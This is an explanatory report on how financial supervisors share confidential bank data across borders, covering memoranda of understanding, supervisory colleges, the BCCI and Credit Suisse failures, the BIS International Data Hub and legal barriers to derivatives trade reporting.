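Republicans in Congress argued that the Office duplicates work the Council could do. This may be true of some of its research, but not of the repo data, which no regulator had before. More than 50 former officials and academics, including former chairs of the Federal Reserve, defended the Office in a June 2025 letter, saying it fills gaps in research. Feldberg argued in *This is not the time to disable our financial early warning system* that the cuts came just as financial innovation and uncertainty were growing.

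One possible remedy is to end the Treasury's control over the Office's resources. A bill that Representative Bill Foster introduced on January 16, 2026, would give the director sole control of the budget and staffing and set a minimum for both, according to congress.wiki's *Enhancing Financial Stability Research and Oversight Act* (2026). The page lists no progress on the bill since then.

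## Sharing one bank's data across borders: memoranda of understanding and supervisory colleges

A supervisor can usually demand data only within its own country, but large banks operate in more than one. The home supervisor, in the country where a banking group has its headquarters, is responsible for the group as a whole. Host supervisors, in the other countries where the group operates, oversee the local parts. Each has information the other needs, but secrecy laws forbid them to share it unless certain conditions are met.

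Supervisors have two main ways to meet those conditions. A memorandum of understanding, usually not legally binding, sets out what authorities will share and how they will protect it. A supervisory college is a standing group of the home and host supervisors of one bank. Both work fairly well for a large bank's main supervisors, but less well for supervisors in countries where its operations are small. They also cannot make a supervisor act on what it learns, which was a bigger problem than missing information when Credit Suisse failed in 2023.

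### Following one audit finding from Frankfurt to London

In April 2019 the ECB, which supervises the largest banks in the euro area, signed a *Memorandum of Understanding for supervisory cooperation* with two British authorities, the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA). They needed it because the EU law that governed how they shared information would stop applying in Britain.

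Suppose the internal auditors of a Frankfurt bank find that a computer system has been understating losses at the bank's London branch. The ECB can demand the audit report, so it can easily get the facts from the bank if head office has them. But a host country's privacy laws can prevent a branch from sending customer details even to its own parent. The Basel Committee's *Principles for effective supervisory colleges* (2014), which include an annex on what a memorandum of understanding should contain, state that a bank should not operate in a country where such obstacles are significant.

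The ECB's staff now have the report and are bound by professional secrecy. According to a footnote in the ECB's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2021) with New York's financial regulator, the ECB can share confidential information with an authority outside the EU only if that authority's secrecy rules are equivalent to the EU's. The European Banking Authority (EBA), an EU agency, assesses whether they are. EBA (2025) confirmed that authorities in Britain, China and Peru, among others, meet the standard for banking supervision. It also updated its assessment of Serbia, which had replaced three articles of its banking law.

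Equivalence is mainly a judgement about laws, but officials can ignore even strict secrecy laws. The Basel Committee therefore lists reliability as a separate criterion, which covers a foreign counterpart's ability to protect information in practice, including its judicial and political credibility. Reliability is harder to assess than a statute, and a supervisor that doubts a counterpart's reliability will probably not want to say so in public.

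Britain passes the equivalence test, so the ECB can send the report. The finding concerns a serious weakness in the bank's controls, and the ECB has said it intends to share such findings without waiting for a request. If the Bank of England had to ask, it would need to explain the facts behind the request, why it needs the information and who else is likely to see it. The ECB could refuse if sharing would break the law, fall outside the memorandum, take disproportionate effort or harm the public interest. It intends to give reasons for any refusal, but "public interest" could justify almost any refusal. The Bank of England could not sue over a refusal, because the memorandum is only a statement of intent.

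The Bank of England may use the report only for lawful supervisory purposes. The limit is tighter for the FCA, which checks the soundness of some firms and also polices how firms treat customers and markets, but may use the ECB's information only to check soundness. If the audit finding suggested that the bank had misled its customers, the FCA could not use it under this memorandum to take action against the bank for doing so.

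If the Bank of England wants to pass the report on, it generally needs the ECB's written consent, which the ECB will not unreasonably withhold, and a promise of secrecy from the new recipient. Asking every time would be slow, so the memorandum lists some authorities that can receive information without prior consent if they need it for specified supervisory tasks. The British ones include the body that pays depositors when a bank fails. The Bank of England must then notify the ECB within 30 days, or once a quarter for routine exchanges with the FCA. New York and the ECB have a similar arrangement, with monthly notices.

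The last risk is a demand that the recipient cannot simply decline. Suppose a court in London orders the Bank of England to hand over the report. The Bank has promised to warn the ECB, if the law allows. If the ECB objects, the Bank will take "all available and appropriate steps" to resist, including a legal challenge, and will point out that disclosure could damage future exchanges. The agreement with New York is a little weaker and requires only "reasonable steps", where possible and appropriate.

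These promises follow the third Core Principle, including its exception for court orders and mandates from a legislature. When the law compels disclosure, the Basel Committee's *The Core Principles and assessment criteria* (2024) requires the supervisor to promptly tell the authority that supplied the information what it must release and why. The ECB therefore gets a warning and someone to argue its case, but it cannot veto the disclosure. This means a memorandum cannot give a government an absolute guarantee of secrecy.

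Breaking the memorandum carries no legal penalty, although national secrecy laws may punish an official who leaks. Any of the authorities can leave with 30 days' notice, or without waiting if the other side's secrecy rules are no longer equivalent. The duty to protect information already shared continues after an authority leaves. The main deterrent to a breach is probably that the injured authority will stop sharing. That threat is serious between the authorities in London and Frankfurt, which supervise many of the same banks, but less credible from a small country with little to offer in return.

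Authorities also use memoranda for companies other than banks. In January 2026 the EU's three financial supervisory authorities signed one with their British counterparts on overseeing critical technology suppliers, according to Agence Europe's *European Supervisory Authorities and UK financial regulators sign Memorandum of Understanding* (2026). Most supervisory memoranda are between two authorities, but pooling data on many large banks required a multilateral agreement.

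### Who sits in a college and what they receive

A supervisory college lets a bank's supervisors in different countries share their findings with one another. Without one, a bank with operations in thirty countries would need many separate two-way conversations, and no host supervisor would hear what the others had found. Principle 13 of the Core Principles makes the home supervisor responsible for setting up a college for any banking group with material operations abroad. According to the Basel Committee's *Progress report on the implementation of principles for effective supervisory colleges* (2017), more than 60 banks had a college in June 2017. Wells Fargo, one of the largest American banks, did not have one because most of its business was in the United States.

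The 2014 principles leave most choices to the home supervisor, including who can join. They also acknowledge that members may share less as a college grows. Many home supervisors deal with this by having a small core college and a larger universal one, with different information for each:

| Host supervisor's position | Typical member | What it receives |
|---|---|---|
| Core college | A country where the bank has some of its most important operations | Detailed risk assessments, and often the bank's plans for capital and for meeting withdrawals |
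| Universal college | One of a wider group of hosts, though not necessarily all of them | The bank's general risk profile and an account of how each authority supervises it |
| Outside the college | A country with a small branch | Whatever the home supervisor arranges, such as a newsletter, a call or a workshop |

The core colleges that the Basel Committee looked at in 2017 had between three and ten members. For the largest banks, the core college should meet at least once a year, and members can exchange documents through a secure website between meetings. Members keep risk assessments confidential within the college, much as supervisors keep their ratings of banks from the public.

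A subsidiary can be a small part of a banking group but important to its host country, which the table does not show. Suppose a bank's subsidiary accounts for 1 percent of the group's assets but holds a third of all deposits in a small country. The home supervisor has little reason to spend time on the subsidiary, even though the host has good reason to worry about the group. Under the principles, home supervisors should consider a bank's importance to the host country as well as to the group, and explain their criteria for membership, but they still decide who joins.

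Hosts of branches depend even more on what the home supervisor tells them. A subsidiary is a separate company, usually with its own capital, whereas a branch is legally part of the foreign parent. If the parent fails, the branch fails too, even if it was well run. The host therefore needs to know about the parent's health, but it may be outside the college if its branch is small, because Principle 13 only calls for including hosts with a "significant branch".

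One of a college's main jobs is to assess risk jointly. Typically, the home supervisor presents its view of the whole group, each host presents its view of the local operation, and the home supervisor then adjusts its own. For example, if head office has a strict policy on property lending but the subsidiaries in three countries are ignoring it, only the hosts can report that. Some colleges also inspect the bank together.

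Outside the EU, colleges generally do not make decisions. Each supervisor remains responsible for its own part of the bank and can ignore the others' advice, although under Principle 13 it should, where possible, consult the supervisor that provided information before acting on it. EU supervisors use a formal process to reach joint decisions on how much capital a group and its subsidiaries need. Supervisors from outside the EU can contribute but are not bound by the result.

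The college also coordinates its dealings with the bank. The home supervisor gathers requests for information so that the bank does not have to answer the same question repeatedly. Hosts normally put their own questions to local managers first, then to the home supervisor if the managers cannot answer. The bank's executives may attend part of a meeting to present their strategy and the risks they see. Afterwards the supervisors should give the bank consistent messages, since a bank that hears different things in two countries can choose the one it prefers. Many banks told the Basel Committee that they wanted more feedback on what colleges had discussed, according to its *Progress report on the implementation of principles for effective supervisory colleges* (2015).

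### What the Basel Committee's reviews found

In the 2015 review, home and host supervisors both thought that colleges had continued to improve. Legal arrangements had improved too, but the Basel Committee concluded that trust and mutual understanding mattered at least as much. Preparing for a crisis was the hardest part of the colleges' work, partly because some of it had moved to separate crisis management groups, which bring together the authorities that would handle the failure of a very large bank.

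Two years later the Committee surveyed supervisors again and found more progress in sharing information but many of the same obstacles, including legal constraints, "real or perceived". A perceived constraint can be enough to prevent sharing, because an official who is unsure whether the law permits it can get into trouble for a leak but rarely for staying silent. Supervisors also hesitated when a request did not explain why the information was needed, and replied slowly when nobody was sure what the existing agreement covered. The review listed unenforceability among the main limitations of memoranda.

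Home supervisors were more satisfied with colleges than hosts were. They more often "strongly" agreed that colleges shared the right amount and kinds of information, while hosts more often just agreed. Hosts were also less sure how much their contributions affected the final risk assessment. Home supervisors were not solely to blame. Most hosts thought they had useful information about preparing for a crisis, but most also rated their own contribution to those discussions as limited or nonexistent. Running a college also takes a lot of staff time, and most home supervisors that also ran a crisis management group named a lack of resources as a key obstacle.

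The Basel Committee found that host supervisors of smaller operations, such as branches, often had the most difficulty preparing for a crisis. It recommended giving them regular updates without overburdening the home supervisor. That is sensible, but it leaves the host relying on the home supervisor's goodwill when that supervisor is busiest.

These findings deserve some caution because supervisors were largely assessing their own work. They are also old, and the Basel Committee still listed the 2017 review as current in 2026, so it is hard to know whether sharing has improved since. The Committee's *Supervisory colleges* (2026) restates the 2014 principles with few changes. These are guidelines, and neither the Committee's compliance reviews nor the IMF and World Bank assessments cover them. The IMF and World Bank assessments do cover Principle 3, which calls for evidence that arrangements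 with foreign supervisors work in practice.

### BCCI: too little information, then too little action

The Bank of Credit and Commerce International (BCCI) had offices in about 70 countries when regulators shut it down in July 1991. For years, its managers had hidden enormous losses with false accounts and fictitious loans.

BCCI's structure made it very hard to supervise. The holding company was in Luxembourg and owned two main banks, one there and one in the Cayman Islands, but managers ran much of the business from London. Until 1987 the two banks had different auditors, so neither auditor saw the whole group. Luxembourg was the home country on paper, but nearly all the business was elsewhere, and no supervisor took responsibility for the whole group.

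Several supervisors, including those of Britain and Luxembourg, began to meet as a college in 1988 to make up for BCCI's lack of a real home supervisor. The attempt failed. The members could combine their figures, but BCCI had falsified many of those figures. A college can reveal that a bank has given two supervisors conflicting information, but it is much less useful when the bank has given all of them the same false information.

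In the spring of 1990, BCCI's auditor, Price Waterhouse, reported that some of the bank's transactions were false or deceitful, and the Bank of England learned of this. BCCI stayed open for another 15 months. The Bank of England hoped that the government of Abu Dhabi, by then the majority shareholder, would put in money and reorganise the group. It ordered a full investigation only in March 1991 and closed BCCI within about two weeks of receiving the results.

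The authorities therefore lacked information at first and then failed to act on what they had. The Bank of England had some reason to hesitate, since closing BCCI would hurt its depositors and the evidence in 1990 was incomplete. But during the delay, people kept putting money into a fraudulent bank. Lord Justice Bingham, who led the official British inquiry, criticised the Bank of England for not pursuing the truth about BCCI hard enough.

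In 1992 the Basel Committee responded with minimum standards that called for a capable home supervisor to oversee each international bank as a whole. The current Core Principles keep this idea. Before licensing a foreign bank, a host must check whether the home supervisor oversees the group worldwide, and the licensing authority must determine that the group's structure will not hinder supervision. These rules would probably have made it much harder for a bank like BCCI to expand. They address the first failure better than the second, because making an authority responsible does not guarantee that it will act quickly.

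### Credit Suisse: plenty of information

Credit Suisse is a better test of modern colleges. The bank had a college, a crisis management group and a clear home supervisor, the Swiss authority FINMA. Switzerland still had to arrange the bank's emergency takeover by its rival UBS in March 2023.

FINMA knew a great deal about the bank's problems. Between 2018 and 2022 it carried out 108 on-site reviews and recorded 382 points the bank needed to address, 113 of which it classed as high or critical risk. Some of the problems were also public. In March 2021 the bank lost about $5.5 billion when Archegos, an American investment firm, collapsed. American and British regulators fined the bank about $388 million over this, but only in July 2023, four months after the rescue.

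The authorities mainly failed to act, though they also lacked some of the powers they needed. FINMA could open proceedings and order improvements, but it could not fine a bank, and it has since asked for that power. This limit partly excuses FINMA. A Swiss parliamentary inquiry mainly blamed the bank's own management, but it criticised FINMA for granting the bank relief from capital rules in 2017. The inquiry also found fault with the flow of information within the Swiss government, which an international college could not have fixed.

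Sharing more of the usual figures would not have helped much either. On March 15, 2023, FINMA and the Swiss central bank announced that Credit Suisse met its capital and liquidity requirements. The takeover came four days later. The bank's main capital ratio had been about 14 percent at the end of 2022, which looked healthy. But a capital ratio gives little indication of whether customers will stay, and withdrawals had cut deposits by 138 billion Swiss francs in the last three months of that year.

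The main foreign authorities were well informed by the time Credit Suisse was rescued. The FSB's October 2023 review of the episode described close cooperation among the Swiss, British and American authorities. The FSB was less satisfied with contact with host countries outside that group, a weakness the Basel Committee had described six years earlier.

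## Pooling many banks' data: the International Data Hub in Basel

A supervisory college brings together the supervisors of one bank, but in September 2008 the authorities needed to know which banks would lose money if a particular borrower failed. Each supervisor knew how much its own banks could lose on Lehman Brothers or on AIG, an insurer that the US authorities rescued the day after Lehman collapsed, but nobody knew the total. Hsu (2023), in *Remarks at the BIS International Data Hub 10th Anniversary Conference*, compared the supervisors to the blind men in the fable who each touch a different part of an elephant.

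The International Data Hub at the BIS in Basel has pooled confidential data on large banks since 2013 so that supervisors can see combined totals. It has succeeded in getting authorities from 11 jurisdictions to share some of their most sensitive figures. It is much harder to tell whether sharing them has made the financial system safer, because almost nobody outside those authorities can see the figures.

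### What a table of banks and insurers can show

In the mid-2000s, large banks favored a trade that looked risk-free. A bank bought a security with the highest credit rating that yielded, say, 0.25 percent, paid 0.15 percent for a credit default swap to insure it against default, and kept the remaining 0.10 percent. The main sellers of this insurance were specialist bond insurers such as Ambac and MBIA, which also had the highest rating.

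The trade rarely appeared in reports to banks' senior managers. A bank could lose money only if the security and the insurer both failed, which most models treated as nearly impossible. Hsu, who was acting head of the OCC when he gave the speech, was working at the US Securities and Exchange Commission at the time of the trade. Examiners there and analysts at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York noticed it at about the same time and compared notes. They made a table showing how much protection each bank had bought from each insurer. Hsu called the totals "eye-opening" but gave no figures.

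Here is an invented version, in billions of dollars:

| | Insurer A | Insurer B | Insurer C | Bank's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank 1 | 6 | 2 | 1 | 9 |
| Bank 2 | 5 | 1 | 2 | 8 |
| Bank 3 | 7 | 0 | 1 | 8 |
| Bank 4 | 6 | 4 | 3 | 13 |
| Insurer's total | 24 | 7 | 7 | 38 |

Suppose each insurer can pay claims of up to $8 billion. Insurer A has sold $24 billion of protection, three times what it can pay, but only someone with all four rows of the table can see this. The largest amount in the table is the $7 billion of protection that Bank 3 bought from A, so each bank's supervisor, seeing only its own bank's row, could reasonably conclude that A can pay.

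The row totals are useful too. Bank 4's supervisor can work out that the bank relies on insurers for $13 billion, but needs the other rows to know that this is unusually high.

The table shows the most the insurers could owe. They would probably have to pay less, since the insured securities are unlikely to all become worthless. The table also works only if someone has chosen the right columns. The American examiners already suspected that the bond insurers were a problem, but the next dangerous borrower might be a firm that nobody was watching.

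### From a crisis report to a permanent hub

The Senior Supervisors Group, a forum for the supervisors of large international banks, avoided having to choose the columns itself. In late 2008 it began asking each bank for its twenty largest exposures to each of three kinds of counterparty (the other party to a deal): banks, other financial firms and non-financial companies. The counterparties that the banks named became the columns, so supervisors could find a dangerous borrower that no one had suspected. The method could still miss a firm that was the twenty-first largest exposure at every bank.

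By the end of 2012, 19 banks from eight countries were reporting. The Senior Supervisors Group's *Progress Report on Counterparty Data* (2014) shows that much of the data was poor. At first the group wanted figures every day, within two business days. In April 2011 it settled for weekly figures within three business days, partly to give banks more time to check them. In 2012 only 13 of the 19 banks met even this standard, and 14 had trouble checking their figures properly before sending them. Fewer than half could update all seven of the most important measures often enough. Two American banks sent worse data than in earlier years, mainly because of staff turnover.

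These failures were informative because the exercise was partly meant to test whether banks could add up their own exposures. A bank that struggles to do this in normal times will probably do worse in a crisis, when its managers and its supervisor both urgently need the answer. The Senior Supervisors Group also found that banks performed better where their national supervisors treated the report as a priority. The quality of the pooled data therefore depended on authorities that could put pressure on individual banks.

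The collection moved to the new hub in March 2013 and expanded from the top 20 to the top 50. The Data Gaps Initiative had called for a common reporting template, which the FSB introduced in three phases.

The first phase covered credit exposures, meaning what a bank would lose if a borrower or trading partner failed. Banks reported their largest counterparties by name, along with simpler figures on their lending to each country and sector.

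The second phase covered funding, so that supervisors could see who a bank's largest lenders were and whether several banks depended on the same ones. Banks often cannot tell who holds the bonds they have issued, because investors trade them. The draft template partly solved this by also having each bank report its holdings of other large banks' bonds. This shows a bank's debts to other reporting banks, but not its debts to, say, a pension fund that has bought its bonds.

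The third phase covered whole balance sheets in much finer detail. The FSB wanted to know, for example, how much dollar funding the largest banks provide to companies in a given country, and when those companies have to repay it. To answer this, a bank has to report an amount for every combination of country, currency and repayment date, rather than separate totals for each. Each further breakdown multiplies the number of combinations. In the simplest version of the FSB's 2011 proposal, a bank would divide its lending among about 30 countries, seven sectors, seven kinds of instrument, seven currencies and three maturities. That makes roughly 30,000 combinations, though many would be empty.

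The FSB hoped to start the three phases by the end of 2012, 2013 and 2014. The first started only a few months late. The FSB (2014) later expected the funding data to arrive in 2015. Reporting for the third phase had started in all the relevant jurisdictions by the end of 2021, according to the IMF and FSB, about seven years after the original target date.

### Who controls the data and who sees them

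The hub has no power over any bank. Each bank reports to its home authority, which collects the data under national law and sends them to Basel. For the third phase, banks in the United States fill in the Federal Reserve's form *FR 2510*, and the Federal Reserve sends the data to the hub through a secure channel. The hub's staff then check the figures for errors, combine them and write reports.

The home supervisors control the hub through the Hub Governance Group. According to *Overview of data on G-SIFIs*, a presentation by the FSB's secretariat (Oung, 2013), each jurisdiction has one vote and decisions must be unanimous. The United States, with eight G-SIBs, therefore has no more votes than a country with a single G-SIB. The unanimity rule makes joining safer, because a member can block any new use of its banks' data, but it also lets one member stop a change that all the others want.

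The members signed a single multilateral memorandum of understanding. Separate agreements between every pair of the 11 jurisdictions would have required 55 documents. Tissot and Bese Goksu, statisticians at the BIS and the IMF, report in their 2017 paper *Monitoring systemic institutions for the analysis of micro-macro linkages and network effects* that the authorities assessed one another's confidentiality rules before joining. Oung also listed reciprocity among the controls, which presumably means that an authority has to contribute data to receive any. The Federal Reserve argued that without its reporting form, the United States might not be able to contribute to the international work.

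Access depends on what the data reveal. The most sensitive figures link two named institutions, such as Bank X's loans to Bank Y. They expose both banks, even though Bank Y may not report to the hub and its supervisor may not be a member. Figures on Bank X's loans to property companies in Brazil, for example, are less sensitive because they do not name the borrowers, but they still reveal one bank's business. The hub therefore adds together several banks' figures of this kind before sharing them with anyone other than the supervisors.

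| Recipient | What it can see | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Designated staff at the reporting banks' home supervisors | The hub's standard reports, including links between named institutions | Membership, with limits on access and use |
| The same supervisors | Other members' raw data | A request and prior consent |
| Designated staff at the IMF, the FSB and the BIS | Special reports containing only aggregates | Approval by all the home supervisors |
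| Everyone else | Nothing | None |

The BIS houses the hub but, as an institution, receives the same kind of aggregate reports as the IMF. The hub's staff work as agents for the supervisors, so they handle bank-level data that their colleagues elsewhere in the BIS are not supposed to see.

A country has a seat at the hub only if it is home to a reporting bank. This leaves out the supervisors of many countries where the reporting banks do business, and small host countries can miss out, as they can with supervisory colleges.

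The FSB originally expected access to widen with each phase. *Potential use of G-SIB I-I and I-A data for policy* (Rahmouni-Rousseau, 2014) showed home supervisors receiving data in the first phase, national central banks joining in the second, and the three international institutions joining in the third. In 2017 the hub's members and those institutions were still settling the practical details. The BIS now says the institutions receive special reports "from time to time".

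Tissot and Bese Goksu defend this caution, arguing that sharing builds trust and that each step has to succeed before the next. They are probably right, since a leak in the first year could have ended the project. But the caution leaves the IMF and the FSB, which are responsible for watching the whole system, with less detail than supervisors who mainly watch particular banks.

### Which banks are missing

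According to Hsu, 25 G-SIBs (more than 80 percent of all G-SIBs) and five banks important mainly in their own countries reported to at least one of the hub's datasets in October 2023. This appears to be the latest public count.

The hub does not publish the names of the missing banks. Tissot and Bese Goksu say only that some G-SIBs are headquartered in jurisdictions that do not take part. The official list of G-SIBs at the time of Hsu's speech had 30 names, including four Chinese banks and Credit Suisse, which had just become part of UBS. Removing those five leaves exactly 25, so the missing banks were most likely the Chinese ones.

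It is unclear why the four banks would be outside the Hub. China may not want to share the data, or the existing members may not all be satisfied with its confidentiality rules. Either way, the gap is serious because the four include some of the largest banks in the world.

The hub can have some data on a bank that does not report to it. If American and European banks have lent that bank large amounts, it will appear among their top 50 counterparties. However, the hub has no data on the bank's own lending. If a large borrower in Asia failed, the reports would show the losses of the banks inside the hub, but not whether a bank outside it had lent the same borrower ten times as much.

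### What the banks objected to

Banks wanted to report less to the hub and to start later, though they did not oppose it outright. In an October 2013 letter to the FSB, *Financial Stability Board (FSB) Common Data Template Workshop*, four associations (the IIF, GFMA, TCH and FFI) asked for at least 12 months to prepare for each template, instead of the six the FSB seemed to have in mind. They also wanted to start with no more than ten sources of funding per bank, and complained that the new reports overlapped with others that European authorities were developing.

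Some of the objections were legal. The draft asked banks for data from affiliated companies, such as investment funds, that they did not fully control. The associations pointed out that the trustees of such a fund may have no duty to answer the bank's requests, and that privacy and "firewall" laws in some countries restrict what the bank can obtain. They suggested that the authorities ask the funds directly, which would be reasonable where the authorities have the power to do so.

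The FSB and the banks also disagreed about the reporting date. The FSB was considering the last Wednesday of the period, while the banks preferred the end of the month, when they already prepare other reports and have checks in place. The associations guessed that the FSB was worried about unusual movements at month-end, such as jumps in deposits. If so, the FSB had the better argument, because even accurate figures are misleading if they come from an untypical day.

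The most convincing complaint was about definitions. Schraa (2015), in *Comments on the revised Phase 3 template*, wrote for the Institute of International Finance, a global association of financial firms, that the draft instructions were too vague. They did not make clear whether a government's pension fund should count as a government or as a pension fund. If a Dutch bank owned an American company with a branch in London, a loan to that branch could count as lending to the Netherlands, the United States or Britain. At a workshop the answer seemed to be the United States, but some bankers were still unsure afterwards.

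The hub's totals are meaningless if thirty banks answer even such trivial-sounding questions in different ways. Anyone pooling test results from several AI developers would face the same problem.

Schraa also asked the FSB to begin with ten countries per bank instead of 35. The banks seem to have lost that argument, because the American form now covers each bank's top 35 countries. In 2019 the Federal Reserve estimated that the form would take the reporting banks a total of 18,176 hours a year once it was running. That is about 2,300 hours for each of the eight American G-SIBs, or slightly more than one full-time employee. Even if the real figure is several times higher, it is small for a global bank.

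The 2013 letter also questioned whether the authorities knew what they would do with the data, and described their plans as still "nascent". This objection is harder to dismiss than the complaints about cost.

### How much use the data have been

The best example of the data's usefulness predates the hub. In 2011 investors feared that Greece would default, and their doubts soon spread to Portugal, Ireland, Italy and Spain, and to the banks in those countries. Hsu said the Senior Supervisors Group's report was then the only way for authorities to see in full how exposed banks were to these governments and to one another. That may be slightly overstated, since European stress tests had published some banks' holdings of government debt in 2010 and 2011. But those tests did not cover American banks, which the supervisors' report did.

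There is less evidence from the years since the hub began operating. The IMF and FSB reported that German authorities use data on the largest institutions, along with several other sources, to look for systemic risk and decide how to respond. Hsu listed studies the hub has done for its members on subjects such as derivatives and mismatches between the currencies banks borrow and lend in. Neither source identifies a decision that would have been different without the hub.

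Hsu spoke at an event celebrating the hub less than seven months after Credit Suisse's rescue but did not mention the bank, which would have been an obvious example. Credit Suisse had reported to the top 20 exercise from its first month, so the hub should have been well placed to show which other large banks would suffer if Credit Suisse failed in March 2023. Perhaps the reports were useful and the details were secret, but a listener could not have known that from the speech.

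Slow reporting may be part of the problem. The Senior Supervisors Group started with daily figures in 2008, while Hsu described the hub's reports as based on monthly and quarterly datasets. The FSB foresaw the need for faster data, and its 2011 proposal included an option to ask banks for extra or more frequent data at about five days' notice. That would help in a crisis that builds over weeks, as the euro area's did, but Credit Suisse was forced into a sale four days after an official assurance that it was sound.

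Hsu thought the main benefits came less from the reports than from asking and answering the right questions together. This is believable, because a phone call between two agencies led to the original table. But such benefits are nearly impossible to measure, and the claim comes from the head of a member agency.

Outsiders have little to check it against. The US government's public data catalogue lists the American part of the collection, *Report of Institution-to-Aggregate Granular Data on Assets and Liabilities*, but the data are not public. In 2011 the FSB planned for a small group to recommend, within a year of the launch, which standardised figures from the template to publish. It reasoned that data on a bank's exposures to whole countries or sectors are not always sensitive, and that some banks already disclosed them. More than 13 years after the launch, the BIS still says that only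 the supervisors and the selected international institutions can receive the data.

The members could allow a fairer test by releasing old reports. Publishing a table of who had lent to whom in 2011 is unlikely to start a bank run today, and researchers could use it to check whether the totals had pointed to the banks and countries that later got into trouble. Under the hub's rules, every member would probably have to agree to the release.

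## When law blocks sharing: foreign access to derivatives trade data

The hub's members checked one another's secrecy rules before they shared any data, whereas governments required firms to report derivatives trades before dealing with the secrecy laws that restricted sharing. In 2009 the G20's leaders agreed that firms should report every privately negotiated derivatives contract to a central database, and by 2015 most large economies had rules requiring it. But secrecy and privacy laws stopped some firms from naming the other party to a trade, and other laws kept the databases closed to nearly all foreign authorities. Governments had removed many of these obstacles by 2018, but few databases had given a foreign authority direct access.

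### What firms report, and where

A derivative is a contract whose value depends on something else, such as an interest rate, a share price or whether a company repays its debts. The credit default swaps that banks bought from Ambac and MBIA are one kind. Firms trade some derivatives on exchanges and negotiate others privately ("over the counter"). These private contracts were among the gaps in authorities' data in 2008. The FSB's *Thematic Review on OTC Derivatives Trade Reporting* (2015) says the G20 wanted trade reporting to make the market more transparent, reduce systemic risk and help authorities catch abuses such as insider trading.

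Firms send the reports to a trade repository, a database that records each contract soon after the parties agree to it, and any later changes. The industry first tried to concentrate reporting in a few repositories, but competition and national rules led to many more. FSB (2014) counted 25 in 11 jurisdictions, including some that had not yet opened. Seven jurisdictions, including Hong Kong, India and Russia, did not let firms use a foreign repository to meet domestic reporting rules.

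Jurisdictions made fairly good progress on reporting itself. By November 2015, 19 of the FSB's 24 member jurisdictions had reporting rules covering more than 90 percent of transactions in their markets, according to the FSB's *OTC Derivatives Market Reforms* (2015).

### One trade in two repositories

Suppose Bank A has sold its customers $500 million of insurance against an airline's default. To protect itself, it buys the same insurance from Bank B, which is in another country. Each bank reports its trades to a repository in its own country.

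Bank A's authority sees both sets of contracts and may conclude that Bank A has little to lose. It cannot see that Bank B has sold another $10 billion of insurance on the same airline and could not pay it all. Bank B's authority can see this danger, but not that Bank A has promised the money to its own customers. Only someone with both authorities' records could tell that the airline's failure might bring down both banks. If the law also forbids Bank A from naming Bank B in its report, Bank A's authority does not know which foreign authority to ask.

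### Laws that hid the other party's name

Three kinds of law could stop a firm from naming its counterparty. Data protection laws restrict the use of personal information, client confidentiality rules forbid banks to reveal their customers' business, and blocking statutes restrict what people may disclose to foreign authorities. These laws rarely stopped a firm from reporting under its own country's rules. They caused problems when another country required the report, because the firm could then obey one government only by breaking the law of another.

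Customers could often remove the legal barrier by consenting. In 2015, twelve jurisdictions required consent in at least some cases. Some accepted a standing consent for all future trades, while others required a new one for each trade. Banks found it easy to get consent from new customers but harder to get it from customers who did not plan to trade again. Some banks also said they could not get consent from governments and sovereign wealth funds.

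In Mexico, secrecy rules prevented full reporting of some trades even when the customer consented. In Saudi Arabia, the central bank also had to approve reports to foreign repositories.

Five regulators, in Australia, Canada, Hong Kong, Singapore and the United States, responded by letting firms leave out the other party's name, a practice known as masking. Some relied mainly on firms' own statements that a foreign law required it. At least one, the American regulator, eventually required firms to replace the name with a code, which shows when several of a bank's trades are with the same unnamed party.

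Masking was fairly rare. The FSB's *Trade reporting legal barriers* (2018) found that masked trades typically made up 5 percent or less of the total, and an even smaller share by value. The highest figure was 11 percent, for equity derivatives at one repository. A small share could still matter if the missing names belonged to a few important firms, and the percentages do not show whether they did.

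The figures may also be incomplete. The EU does not allow masking and reported a rate of zero, yet firms told the FSB that they masked trades in their EU reports because of laws in 54 jurisdictions. The FSB had limited success exploring such discrepancies with the firms.

Changing the law did not always solve the problem. France removed its consent requirement in December 2016, but in 2018 three regulators still listed France among the countries whose laws could justify masking names. The names missing from older reports were also hard to recover. Korea said privacy law made this impossible, and other countries pointed out that customers had no incentive to give consent for old trades.

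### The American demand for indemnity

Foreign authorities faced a different obstacle in the United States. Under the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, an authority that wanted data from an American repository had to promise to keep the data secret and to pay any legal costs the data might cause the repository or its regulator, usually the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC). The promise to pay, known as indemnification, was supposed to protect confidentiality, according to *Dodd-Frank fix* (2016), an article from the derivatives trade association FIA.

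An official of the US Securities and Exchange Commission told Congress that most foreign governments had no legal authority to make such a promise (Treasury & Risk, *SEC Wants Change in Dodd-Frank*, 2012). Few regulators can commit public money without knowing how much they might owe. Some foreign regulators were considering a similar demand on American agencies, according to a 2012 committee report from the US House of Representatives.

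Canadian firms reported to repositories in the United States because Canada had none. Under the rule, the Bank of Canada therefore could not look directly at trades reported under Canadian rules without indemnifying an American company and an American regulator. The rule also applied to other US agencies, including the Office of Financial Research. The CFTC's *Amendments to the Swap Data Access Provisions of Part 49* (2018) notes that no eligible authority, foreign or American, had ever signed the agreement.

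Congress repealed the indemnity requirement on December 4, 2015, in the FAST Act, a law mostly about transport. In *Statement of Commissioner J. Christopher Giancarlo on Enactment of the FAST Act*, Giancarlo (2015), then a member of the CFTC, complained that seven years after the financial crisis regulators still could not fully see what the world's financial firms owed one another. He blamed the indemnity requirement for preventing international data sharing.

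The CFTC only finished rewriting its own rules in June 2018. A foreign regulator still has to satisfy the CFTC that it is a suitable recipient, sign a confidentiality arrangement and ask only for data within its own area of responsibility. The repository then has up to 180 days to provide access. The standard form for the arrangement was still in the federal rules in September 2026, according to CustomsMobile's reprint of *Appendix B to Part 49*. It is unclear whether any foreign regulator has completed the process.

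### Europe's extra agreement

The EU made access depend on whether the foreign country had its own repository. A country without a repository needed only a memorandum of understanding with the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), which two Australian authorities had signed by 2015. ESMA's *Article 76 cooperation arrangements* shows that this route is still open if the foreign authority guarantees professional secrecy.

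A country that did have a repository also needed an international agreement with the EU. American officials said that under US law this would be a treaty, which they might have no authority to negotiate. By 2018 no country had tried to get direct access this way. The EU probably wanted access to the other country's data in return, which is reasonable. But the rule made access hardest for the countries that had followed the G20's wishes and set up repositories.

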